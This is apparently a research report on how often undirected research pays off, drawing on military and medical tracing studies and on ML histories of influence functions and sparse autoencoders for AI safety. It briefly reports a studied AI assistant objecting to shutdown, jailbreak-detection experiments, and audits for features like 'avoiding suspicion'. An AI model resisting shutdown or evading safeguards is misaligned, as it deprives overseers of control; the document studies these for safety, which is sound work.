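There is no single correct limit on how far back to trace, so a percentage from backward tracing means little without the period it covers. Tracing today's AI safety methods back only 20 years would leave out the 1986 work that popularised backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks.

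### Which successes to trace

The Hindsight teams mostly studied improved versions of existing weapons, while the TRACES researchers studied things that were new. The howitzer was better than its predecessor because of five to seven events, including the development of a better steel and a way of welding aluminium. Minuteman II needed about 50 technological advances over Minuteman I. Unsurprisingly, engineers supplied most of these. Isenson expected that a study of the first atomic bomb would instead have found a small number of very important events involving Einstein, Fermi and a few other physicists.

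Each sponsor also had an interest in the result. The Department of Defense wanted to know how to manage military research, and the National Science Foundation needed to justify research without a mission. TRACES covered only five innovations, so the choice of cases could easily have decided its result. Hindsight's 20 systems were not a random sample either, although Isenson tried to balance the types of equipment.

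The same problem limits what the second medical study can show about the first. Grant and colleagues changed both the branch of medicine and the method, so either change could explain the gap between 62% and their 2% to 21%. They could not repeat the original procedure, which is a good reason to distrust the 62%, but their own percentages do not show what the right figure for heart and lung medicine would have been.

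### What counts as basic

Hindsight called research "undirected" only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. Such research was typically a small project by one or two university scientists. Research that a physicist pursued out of curiosity within a missile programme would probably have counted as directed. Isenson called his definitions arbitrary and said they described only the two ends of a spectrum.

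TRACES categorized events by the researcher's motive, and a separate team classified the events for each innovation with a good deal of discretion. For instance, Hindsight treated the development of a new material as technology, but a TRACES team could have called similar work non-mission research if nobody had a specific application in mind.

Comroe and Dripps used "basic" in yet another sense. They counted research as basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if the researcher was studying patients in order to treat a disease. Since 62% of the key articles were basic but only 41% had no clinical purpose, at least 21% were basic research with a clinical purpose. That is at least a third of the basic research, so the 41% is closer than the 62% to what this reference calls undirected.

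Hindsight's 0.3% is a poor guide to how much AI safety has benefited from research done for other reasons, because it excludes almost all research with a practical goal. Research on making machine translation more accurate has such a goal, but it counts as undirected here because the goal is not safety. About 27% of Hindsight's events were aimed at a general technological need rather than the requirements of a particular weapon, and over 80% were used in more than one weapon. Much machine learning research is more like this work on general components than like research driven by a lone scientist's curiosity.

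### Counting the transistor once

All four studies calculated percentages by counting events or publications, which gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major discovery. Isenson defended this by arguing that the transistor would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors had been large and leaky, the transformers had needed huge iron cores and the power had come from lead batteries. Since the computer needed all these advances, he treated them as equally valuable.

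This is a reasonable way to divide credit for one finished machine when every part is essential and nothing could replace it. The Shapley value would also give equal shares in that case. But some essential parts are easier to replace than others. If one group had failed to make a small capacitor, another might well have succeeded. The transistor was also the reason many of the other parts existed. Hindsight describes how engineers developed compact tantalum capacitors because bulky ones would have wasted the transistor's small size. Counting the transistor and the capacitor as one event each leaves out that the first led to the second.

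Isenson himself wrote that where basic science did contribute to a weapon, its value was comparatively great. If each of the 64 science events were worth ten technology events, science would account for half of the total value instead of 9%. Nobody knows whether ten is the right number, and the teams tried and failed to develop a measure of value for money. Without such a measure, the share of events can't show what share of the benefit came from science.

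### Payoffs outside the count

Isenson thought that most of the benefits of undirected research were ones his teams did not count. The largest was that universities trained the scientists and engineers who later did the directed work. In 1965 the department employed, directly or indirectly, about 26% of the country's scientific and engineering talent. Undirected research also produced instruments, because scientists who wanted to observe every aspect of a phenomenon built unusually precise equipment, which applied scientists and engineers then adopted.

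He suspected a third route but had not established it. Graduate students often write theses on the properties of a particular material or device, and publishers may collect their measurements in the handbooks that engineers use. This route could be important because almost all the technological advances in the study depended on new information about materials or devices.

Leaving out these benefits makes undirected research look less useful than it was. But counting them might not favour it over directed research, because students learn on directed projects too. Isenson singled out graduates of universities with defence-related programmes as especially valuable to the department. A fair comparison would require knowing how much more or less people learn when they choose their own questions.

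### The missing failures

Isenson stated that his teams had studied only successes. He accepted that critics might object to the lack of a control group of projects that had led to nothing, but replied that failures are extremely difficult to define. The Navaho missile never entered service, yet it was among the most prolific sources of technology for other weapons. Disproving a hypothesis can be as important as proving one, so perhaps only inconclusive research should count as failure. But someone would then have to distinguish inconclusive research from unfinished research, which he considered beyond his teams.

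Navaho is a good example of salvage and shows why a project's failure is different from the failure of the research within it, but it does not justify leaving failures out. The teams could have listed research projects from 1950 and checked how many had contributed to any of the 20 systems by 1965. They already had the necessary date and definition of use, and they would not have needed a theory of what makes research a failure.

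Without such a list, some of the report's inferences do not follow. From the number and cost of the successful events, Isenson suggested as one possible conclusion that the budget for science should be about 10% of the budget for weapons technology. This works only if both kinds of research failed at similar rates. He also assumed that management styles that appeared less often among the successes must have failed more often, but they may have been less common to begin with.

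Another finding has the same weakness. In several cases, a scientist had pursued an approach that colleagues thought unpromising, moved elsewhere, found new funding and turned out to be right. Isenson concluded that every field should have several sources of funding. That may be good advice, but the teams had no way to find the scientists who did the same thing and turned out to be wrong.

The report's closest equivalent to a success rate is its comparison of funding sources. The department paid for an estimated 55% to 65% of the country's research in science and technology, but it directly or indirectly funded 94% of the events. A dollar of military money therefore produced roughly 8 to 13 times as many of the events as a dollar from elsewhere. But military research was aimed at weapons, and other research may have had benefits where the teams did not look. A similar comparison that looked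 only for benefits to AI safety would favour directed safety research for the same reason.

The report's cost figures also suggest that the traced events account for only a small share of the department's spending. The median science event cost the department about $60,000, and the median technology event about $45,000. At those prices, all 710 events would have cost about $33 million, or 0.3% of the department's $10 billion. The true total was probably higher, because a few expensive events would raise the average above the median, but even ten times as much would be only about 3%. Some of the remaining money paid for events that the teams missed, for other weapons, or for training and instruments. Some of it produced nothing useful, and tracing successes backwards cannot show how much.

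## Studies that follow research forward from publication

Unlike the Hindsight teams, medical researchers have studied cohorts, which are groups of papers or projects chosen without regard to their outcomes. They look up what became of every member, including the failures, so they can calculate the hit rate directly.

### The 101 promises

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, searched six leading basic science journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked whether, by October 2002, anyone had published a randomised trial of the technology, whether any trial had positive results, and whether doctors were using the technology under licence.

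| Outcome by October 2002 | Articles | Share of the 101 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 19% to 36% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 12% to 28% |
| Licensed clinical use | 5 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| Extensive use | 1 | 1% | 0.2% to 5% |

The intervals use Wilson's method and treat the articles as a sample from a larger set of similar promises. The same articles give a hit rate of 27% or 1%, depending only on the endpoint. The intervals for the two rates do not overlap, so the choice of endpoint matters more here than sampling error. On the scale of safety payoffs, a randomised trial is loosely comparable to use in a safety experiment, and a licence is loosely comparable to use on a deployed model.

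The published counts also differ. A later review, *Animal to human translation*, reports that 16 technologies from the same cohort were tested in trials, with 12 positive results. It describes the promises as based on animal data, so it may have counted more narrowly. The original team reported the higher figures, and Ioannidis (2006) repeated them in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*.

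Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues also found that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. This is the closest finding in medicine to an age at which an evaluator can give up on a promising technology, but it applies only to the first test in humans. A treatment first tested in humans in year 9 could still be licensed in year 25. The follow-up lasted 19 to 24 years, so the team observed the untested technologies for only about 7 to 14 years after the cut-off.

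Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of testing. When an author worked in industry, the technology moved towards human trials about eight times as fast, with a confidence interval of 3 to 19. In his 2006 essay, Ioannidis gives the effect as tenfold for industry authors and threefold for industry funding. In *Materializing research promises* (2004), he infers that companies mostly develop lines of research they joined at the start and seldom pick up work that academics did without them. But companies may have joined projects that were already closest to a product, and the cohort data cannot separate these explanations. If Ioannidis is right, many of the unused findings may have been good but lacked a user. A good machine learning paper could likewise go unused if no safety team took part in the work or heard about it.

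Ioannidis suggests that basic scientists of the period had often promised too much, because they studied one or a few biological pathways in diseases that involve hundreds of genes. On this explanation, the problem lies in the research itself, whereas many people would blame the low rates on a failure to carry good findings into the clinic. He also points out that researchers often leave negative results unpublished. Some of the 74 technologies without a published trial may have failed in tests that nobody reported.

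All 101 articles contained a promise, so they resemble the small group of research lines that someone expected to help. Neither the 27% nor the 5% can therefore be used as the success rate of machine learning research as a whole. The cohort also lacks a comparison group of articles from the same journals without a promise, which would have shown how well a promise predicted success.

### Treatments that worked in animals

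Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) followed treatments instead of articles in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*. They collected 367 animal-tested treatments from 122 systematic reviews, which are surveys that search the literature by a stated method. For 281 of these treatments, at least 10 years had passed since the first animal study. Half of the 281 had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% regulatory approval.

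The 5% matches the licensed share of the 101 promises, but it is an average over very different fields and depends on the mix of diseases. Regulators had approved 20% of the 15 cancer treatments and 1% of the 166 treatments for circulatory diseases. The sample also includes only treatments that attracted enough interest for someone to review them, which probably raises the shares that reached human studies.

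Other cohorts confirm that prominent research is more likely to progress towards clinical use. *Animal to human translation* describes one by Hackam, who followed highly cited animal studies and found that about a third led to randomised trials. Lindl instead started with 51 applications for permission to experiment on animals and found that the results were used very little in the clinic. That study allowed only 10 years for the results to be used, which may have been too short.

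Among the treatments that succeeded, Ineichen and colleagues found a median delay from the first animal study of 5 years to any human study, 7 to a randomised trial and 10 to approval. The longest delays were 44, 58 and 34 years respectively. The medians are too optimistic as forecasts for a new treatment because they leave out every treatment that was still waiting. In 49 cases the first human trial came before the first animal experiment, so the animal work did not lead to those trials. Scoring safety payoffs requires the same check of dates, because a safety method may resemble a paper that appeared after it.

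*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,257 studies from 1990 to 2010 that tested treatments for acute injuries in rats, mice and other small animals. About 20% of the studies had led to human trials. From those, the team identified 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify. Three were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury studied. Four more had approval for that injury with some complication, such as an approval that predated modern trial requirements. Another 29 had approval only for a different use. The success rate is therefore 3.6%, 8% or 43%, depending on which approvals count.

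Some of those 29 drugs, including ciclosporin and statins, are not cases of salvage. Doctors were already giving ciclosporin to transplant patients before 1990, and they were already prescribing statins for high cholesterol. The animal studies of these drugs were themselves attempts to find a second use, and those attempts did not end in approval. The 3.6% is a share of the 83 drugs that reached human trials, so the share of all the drugs in the animal studies that won such an approval must be lower.

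Even directed, late-stage research can have a modest success rate. *The impact on healthcare, policy and practice from 36 multi-project research programmes* describes a follow-up of 28 large trials that the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke funded before 2000. Six (21%) led to improvements in health, and two more only saved money. Economists nonetheless projected a net benefit of $15.2 billion from the programme.

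### Project Retrosight

A single grant can produce several papers and train people who go on to do other work. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and its partners therefore followed grants in Project Retrosight, which Wooding, Hanney and colleagues (2014) describe in *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research*. The researchers listed 1,347 grants for heart and stroke research awarded by funders in Australia, Canada and Britain between 1989 and 1993, and chose 29 to study in detail, 15 basic and 14 clinical. They interviewed the scientists, analysed citations and sent most of the case histories to at least two outside reviewers. A panel of nine then rated the benefits of each grant.

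All 29 grants added to knowledge and research capacity. The researchers concluded that 23 had informed policy or the development of products, 19 had benefited health or health services, and 10 had brought wider economic benefits.

The 19 out of 29 (66%) is not a hit rate, because the team asked grant holders to estimate their own impact and then chose similar numbers of grants with high and low estimates. Even if only a tenth of all the grants had a high impact, they would still have made up about half of the sample. The researchers also gave credit for small contributions. They counted one Australian project as a health benefit because it was part of the international literature that doctors used to justify ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease. A Canadian project on diseased arteries in salmon earned economic credit because it led to work that helped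 show that farmed salmon is a safe source of omega-3 fats.

The comparison between basic and clinical research is more informative, since the team sampled both in the same way. All 14 clinical projects had some effect beyond academia, compared with 9 of the 15 basic ones. Basic projects scored higher for producing knowledge, averaging 5.4 out of 9 against 4.4 for clinical projects. Wooding and colleagues acknowledge that basic research may need more time to have effects beyond academia.

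In RAND's *New Report Helps Inform Decisions about How Science Should Be Funded* (2011), Steven Wooding advised funders to choose clinical research if they want to help patients within 15 to 20 years, and basic research if they want to build knowledge for the longer term. Retrosight supports the first recommendation well, but it supports the second only in that basic projects produced more academic work. Nobody observed whether that work benefited patients after the 20 years. Within the 20 years, the correlation between a project's ratings for knowledge and for health benefits was only 0.12, so academic success was a poor guide to practical use.

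Retrosight also provides some evidence on whether researchers should have to explain how their work will help. Among the clinical projects, all five with a high impact beyond academia showed signs that the team had thought through how the results might reach practice, compared with only one of the four with low impact. Among the basic projects, all five high-impact teams had a clear clinical motive, but so did three of the six low-impact teams. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in favour of the high-impact basic projects about one time in eight.

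The gap among the clinical projects is harder to attribute to chance, but hindsight could explain part of it. The team inferred forethought largely from case histories it compiled more than a decade after the grants began, and a scientist whose results had changed medical practice might easily remember having planned it that way. Grant applications would be better evidence, and the team read them where they were available. Comparing the predictions in those applications with what later happened would be a fairer test of impact stories.

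### What clinical citations can measure

Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) used citations in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* because nobody can write a case history for every paper in medicine. They counted a paper as a success once a clinical trial or guideline had cited it, which is equivalent to the lowest grade of safety payoff. Of all the 1995 papers in PubMed, a large database of medical research, 25% met this standard within 20 years, or 30% of those that were cited at all.

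The clinical citation rate was 30.4% for papers that dealt only with humans and 14.1% for those the team called fundamental, meaning that none of their index terms were about humans. Fundamental papers also took longer to get their first clinical citation. The 14.1% is a rough baseline for the 101 promising articles. More than a quarter of those led to a randomised trial of the technology itself, which is a much stricter test than a citation. They therefore did far better than ordinary fundamental research, though probably in part because the journals that published them were selective.

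Whether basic research appears at a disadvantage can depend on which outcome a study measures. SSTI, a US organisation that promotes innovation, summarises an analysis of 365,380 grants that the National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 8.4% of the grants led directly to patents, while 30.8% produced research that private-sector patents cited. The economists who did the analysis found no systematic relationship between how basic a grant was and whether patents cited its results.

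Citations can also miss a use that reaches the clinic indirectly. Hutchins and colleagues looked up the papers behind Nobel Prizes in medicine. A 1987 paper on how to alter chosen genes in mice had 1,180 citations, but only one came from a clinical article, although scientists throughout medicine rely on such mice. Four papers from 1984 on the biology of daily rhythms contributed to the 2017 prize, and no clinical article had cited any of them in 33 years. The lack of clinical citations may be fair in the second case, because reviewers of that field have concluded that it needs more work before the discoveries help patients.

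The team then tested how soon after publication they could predict whether a paper would get a clinical citation. They trained a machine learning model on each paper's subject, its citation rate and the subjects of the papers that cited it. With only the first two years of data, the model's predictions were 84% accurate, but always predicting "no" would have been right at least three-quarters of the time, because most papers never get a clinical citation.

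The F1 score is a more revealing measure. It combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model predicted. The model scored 0.56, which is the score it would get if both shares were 56%. In a separate test with more data, the model scored 0.68 and expert reviewers scored 0.52, though the experts had answered a slightly different question, about benefits to health.

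For fundamental papers, the best early sign of clinical use was citation by researchers who worked on human subjects. More citations from molecular biologists alone slightly lowered the predicted chance. The predictions stopped improving about seven years after publication. A similar model for AI safety might use early citations from applied researchers who work near the field, but its developers would first need a large collection of papers whose safety payoffs they already knew.

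### Sleeping beauties

A seven-year record is of little help with papers that attract attention much later. Scholars who study citations call them sleeping beauties. Ke and colleagues rank them by a beauty coefficient, B, which compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its peak year:

B = the sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) ÷ max(1, cₜ) over all years from t = 0 to t = m

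Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication, m is the year citations peak, and ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/m is the height of the line. Each year's shortfall below the line adds to the total. Dividing the shortfall by that year's citations lowers the score of a paper that was already being cited.

Suppose nobody cites a paper in years 0 to 9 and it then peaks at 20 citations in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so B is 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 90. If the paper had drawn 2 citations a year before the same peak, B would be 40.5. If it had drawn none until a peak of 20 in year 20, B would be 190. A paper whose citations rise by the same amount each year until their peak has a B of zero, as does one that peaks in its first year.

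Among the 22 million papers in the main dataset, a score of about 33 was enough for the top 1%, and about 318 for the top 1,000. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one. The highest score in the reshuffled data was 30, while a real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722, so random variation in citations cannot explain the extreme cases.

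The coefficient measures when people began to cite a paper, which may be long after they began to use its ideas. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper is an origin of principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many measurements with a few. By this measure the paper was dormant until 2002, but statisticians had already used the method for decades, usually without citing Pearson. Wayne Zachary's 1977 paper on a small social network is a better example of delayed use. It went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network researchers adopted its data as a benchmark for methods that detect communities.

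Any one neglected paper is very unlikely to be revived later. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance at about one in 1,000 for a paper with few or no citations in its first five years. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) gives a much lower figure for physics, about one in 19,000. Of 989,205 papers that nobody had cited for five years, only 52 averaged at least five citations a year over the next two. This count excludes papers whose revival began after year seven.

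Ke and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sleeping beauties are not exceptional. The two findings are compatible, because a chance of one in 1,000 would still produce 1,000 revivals among a million neglected papers. An evaluator who dismisses one paper that is still uncited after five years will rarely be wrong, but dismissing a million such papers will discard many that later matter. A safety payoff is also easier to achieve than a burst of citations, since only one team needs to use the result.

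### Cohorts for machine learning

None of these studies follows machine learning papers into safety work. Silva and Oduro's classification of conference papers is closer in subject, but it records each paper's topic but not which earlier results the paper used. These sources therefore contain no measured hit rate for directed or undirected machine learning research.

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, awarded grants for AI safety research. These grants would make a convenient cohort because the recipients are known and more than ten years have passed. But the applicants were asking for money to work on safety, so a follow-up would cover only research aimed at safety. It would also have to look for uses of the results, because counting the papers the grants produced would measure only output.

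A study of undirected research should start with ordinary machine learning papers. An evaluator could draw 500 at random from the conferences of 2012 to 2016, record any expected uses the authors mentioned, and check which papers had reached each grade of payoff by a fixed date. If 5 of the 500 had contributed to a safety method, the hit rate would be 1%, with a confidence interval of 0.4% to 2.3%, which would be precise enough to rule out a rate of one in 20. Comparing papers whose authors mentioned a relevant use with the rest would show whether those expectations predicted payoff, although the first group might be too small unless the evaluator sampled extra papers for it.

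Such a study now takes much less work. Entwistle and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude classify 200 of their records as a check on the human reviewers. Language models could similarly search thousands of safety papers for signs that they drew on earlier work. People would still need to check the results, since authors often cite papers that didn't influence their work. The study would also miss anything that AI companies use internally and never publish.

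### Whether medical delays apply to machine learning

Medical research is delayed first until someone takes up a finding, and then while they develop a treatment, test it on patients and obtain approval. Machine learning has little that resembles the second delay. A safety researcher can often download the code for a new method and try it the same week.

The first part, the time before anyone uses a finding, may be no shorter in machine learning than in medicine, because it depends on when somebody has a problem that the finding solves. Medicine already had plenty of doctors and patients in 1979, but the field of AI safety had to grow before people in it could use older machine learning papers.

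The cut-off of 10 to 12 years from the 101 promises is therefore a poor rule for machine learning. It is probably too long for a recent paper on a popular topic, which hundreds of safety researchers may see within months, and it is too short for work published before AI safety was a field. The median delays that Ineichen and colleagues report are also a poor guide, because they combine the wait for a user with years of trials that machine learning does not require.

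AI systems now do part of the research, which makes past delays an even less reliable guide to future ones. They can run experiments faster and search old papers that no person would have time to read. Suppose again that 20 of 100 lines of research will eventually prove useful, with an average delay of 10 years. About 13 will have done so after 10 years, and at the same pace only one more would follow in the next two. If AI cut the average remaining wait to two years at that point, nearly five would follow in those two years, and an evaluator who had stopped counting after 10 years would miss them.

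AI could also reduce the credit due to old research. If a system can work out a method itself, the paper that first described the method has less counterfactual value, even if the system cites it. Cheaper research will probably also mean more papers, and if safety teams can use only a limited number of results, a smaller share of papers will be used. AI's effects work in opposite directions, and records from medicine don't show which will be larger.

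## Machine learning ideas that paid off late or in altered form

Without a measured cohort of machine learning ideas, the best evidence comes from the histories of particular ones. The three below are informative because at some point a competent judge could have called each idea useless for safety, and later events complicated that verdict. For the same reason, they can't be used to estimate how often such ideas pay off.

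### Influence functions

One way to find out which training examples made a model behave as it does is to delete an example, retrain the model and see what changed. Doing this for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a statistical technique from the 1970s to estimate each example's effect without retraining.

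Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average error, or loss, as small as possible. If one training example z gets slightly more weight, the best parameters move slightly, and so does the loss on any test example. Koh and Liang estimate the rate of that change as

influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients ∇L measure how the loss on each example changes as the parameters move. The Hessian H measures how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, a small gradient from one example moves the parameters a long way. Removing one of the n training examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/n.

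The simplest model is an average. Suppose ten numbers average 5 and one of them is 14. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the influence of the 14 on the average is 14 − 5 = 9. Removing it should therefore change the average by −9/10, to 4.1, which is close to the actual average of the other nine numbers, 4.0.

The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Neither assumption holds for most neural networks, but Koh and Liang had evidence that the method worked anyway. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of the 100 most influential examples in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. In another test, they removed all but four young children from a set of hospital records. Three of the four had returned to hospital, and a model trained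 on the remaining records made wrong predictions for many other children. According to the influence scores, each of those four records was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record.

Koh and Liang hoped the approach would become a standard tool for understanding and debugging models. The uses they listed, such as finding mislabelled data, were not specific to AI safety. However, Liang had received one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 safety grants, so even this work is hard to classify as directed or undirected research.

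The network in the digit test had only 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the comparison on larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence and compared that ranking with the one from actual retraining. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

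| Network, from shallow to deep | Digits, hardest test image | Digits, median test image | Photographs, hardest test image | Photographs, median test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. But at that scale the retraining results were unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained the model a little longer on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues later argued in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) that the validation procedures might be causing the apparent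 fragility.

The method survived because researchers changed what they used it to estimate. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae and colleagues (2022) found that the formula was a poor estimate of what retraining would do. It was a good estimate of how a trained network would change if one example were given more weight, with a penalty for altering the network's other predictions or moving its parameters far.

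A year later, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the repaired method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million. The main obstacle was the size of H, which has a row for every parameter. The researchers overcame it by extending an approximation that others had devised to speed up training, so this payoff drew on a second piece of undirected research.

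Grosse and colleagues were motivated by safety. One of their examples was an AI assistant that objected to being shut down, and they wanted to know whether such a model was repeating its training text or doing something more sophisticated. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the assistant's reply but were about unrelated subjects. In the largest model, the most influential was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks a departing crew why they cannot stay. The researchers took this and similar results as evidence that the behaviour came from imitation rather than planning.

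This clearly counts as use in a safety experiment, the second grade of payoff, though the evidence has gaps. The team did not test whether the redefined quantity captures what matters about training. They also analysed only the initial training on general text, although the assistant in the example had been trained further.

Later tests have had mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models on controlled data. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*,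 found the scores of single documents too noisy and therefore grouped the documents into 576 categories by topic and format. Making a model forget the topics that scored high for an ability damaged that ability more than random comparisons did, which partly confirmed the grouped scores.

The most direct safety use would be to find the training data behind a bad behaviour and delete it. Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, report that this works on models that have become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data. But *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) describes an attempt on a 7-billion-parameter model in which the chosen behaviours persisted after the highest-scoring examples were removed. The results probably differ because of how concentrated the cause was. Deleting a few documents can work when a small, unusual set produces the behaviour,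 but Grosse and colleagues found that influence on ordinary behaviour is spread over many passages.

Influence functions also compete with methods that need fewer resources. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (2026), note that when a behaviour is obvious from the training documents, a language model can find the responsible documents by reading them. The hard cases are those where the cause is subtle and scattered across the data. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), consider it unclear whether influence functions can reliably identify the data that developers should filter out. Researchers are actively using the method in 2026, but none of these studies shows a developer relying on it to make a public model safer.

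### Sparse coding

Sparse coding began as a theory of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field set out to test the idea that the brain represents each scene with a few active cells out of a great many. Their program looked for a dictionary of patterns from which it could rebuild small patches of natural images, using only a few patterns for each patch. In symbols, it sought a dictionary D and a list of coefficients z such that

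x ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

where x is the image patch. The patterns it found looked like short edges at various angles, which is what many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

A small example shows why the method finds meaningful parts. Suppose an image has only two pixels, both with brightness 1, and the dictionary contains three patterns of equal strength: the left pixel alone, the right pixel alone, and both together. The program could rebuild the image from the first two patterns with coefficients of 1 each, for a total of 2, or from the third pattern alone with a coefficient of about 1.41. A penalty on the total makes it choose the third pattern. If the two pixels often light up together, that pattern also describes what is in the image better.

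During the 2000s, machine learning researchers hoped to improve image recognition by using sparse coding to learn features from unlabelled images. In 2011 Adam Coates, Honglak Lee and Andrew Ng found that k-means, a much simpler way of grouping data, gave better results than a sparse autoencoder, a neural network version of sparse coding. From 2012, large networks that learned directly from labelled photographs outperformed both. Someone judging sparse coding in 2018 would have seen that it was well established in neuroscience, had disappointed in image recognition and had no use in safety.

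The idea returned because interpretability researchers had a problem of the same form. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. If so, researchers need a dictionary with more entries than neurons, of which only a few are active at once. They could therefore put a network's internal activity in the place of the image patch. Older methods solved a fresh optimisation problem for every input, which is too slow for a language model. A sparse autoencoder instead trains a small network to compute the coefficients in one step, by minimising

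‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the activity, the first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. Barez and colleagues trace the technique directly to Olshausen and Field and their successors, so the line of descent is well documented.

Expectations for sparse autoencoders rose quickly. In 2024 Anthropic used them to extract millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including some related to deception, flattery and dangerous content, and could change the model's behaviour by strengthening particular features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling up sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals in a progress update that year. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) described the technique as an effective way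 to discover interpretable features and proposed an improvement to it.

In 2025 many of the same people published the negative results that led the team to cut back this work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested the detectors on unfamiliar ones. They had hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

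| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw activity | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar jailbreaks |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training data |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Fitted the training data and similar requests, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks |
| Features from an autoencoder given extra training on conversations | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |

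A linear probe also takes far less compute than an autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a broader test. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared detectors on 113 datasets under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data. On average, detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers write that promising results repeatedly misled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared each time they found a strong enough simple method to compare with.

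The dictionaries also have internal faults. Barez and colleagues report that 10% to 50% of the entries in a badly tuned autoencoder may never activate, and that often fewer than half the features reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. A monitor that relied on the general feature would miss such cases.

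However, developers and researchers kept finding uses for them. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, lists autoencoder features among the practical tools in its alignment assessment, which is the third grade of payoff. Anthropic used them again on Claude Mythos Preview, and the notes in *White-Box Interpretability* say the features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Barez and colleagues also describe a method that uses autoencoders to label individual words and word fragments in order to remove dangerous knowledge from training data. This method removed the unwanted ability with less damage to other abilities than deleting whole documents did.

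These uses are compatible with the negative results. Someone who already knows which concept to look for can train a probe on examples of it, but an autoencoder doesn't require such examples, so it can find things nobody had thought to look for. Another method might have worked equally well for Anthropic's auditors, in which case the autoencoders made little difference.

### Learning goals from people

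In reinforcement learning, the programmer normally supplies a reward function, a rule that scores what the program does. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem by trying to infer the reward function from the behaviour of an agent that already acted well. They hoped this would help scientists model human and animal behaviour, and help engineers build programs that learn from a skilled demonstrator.

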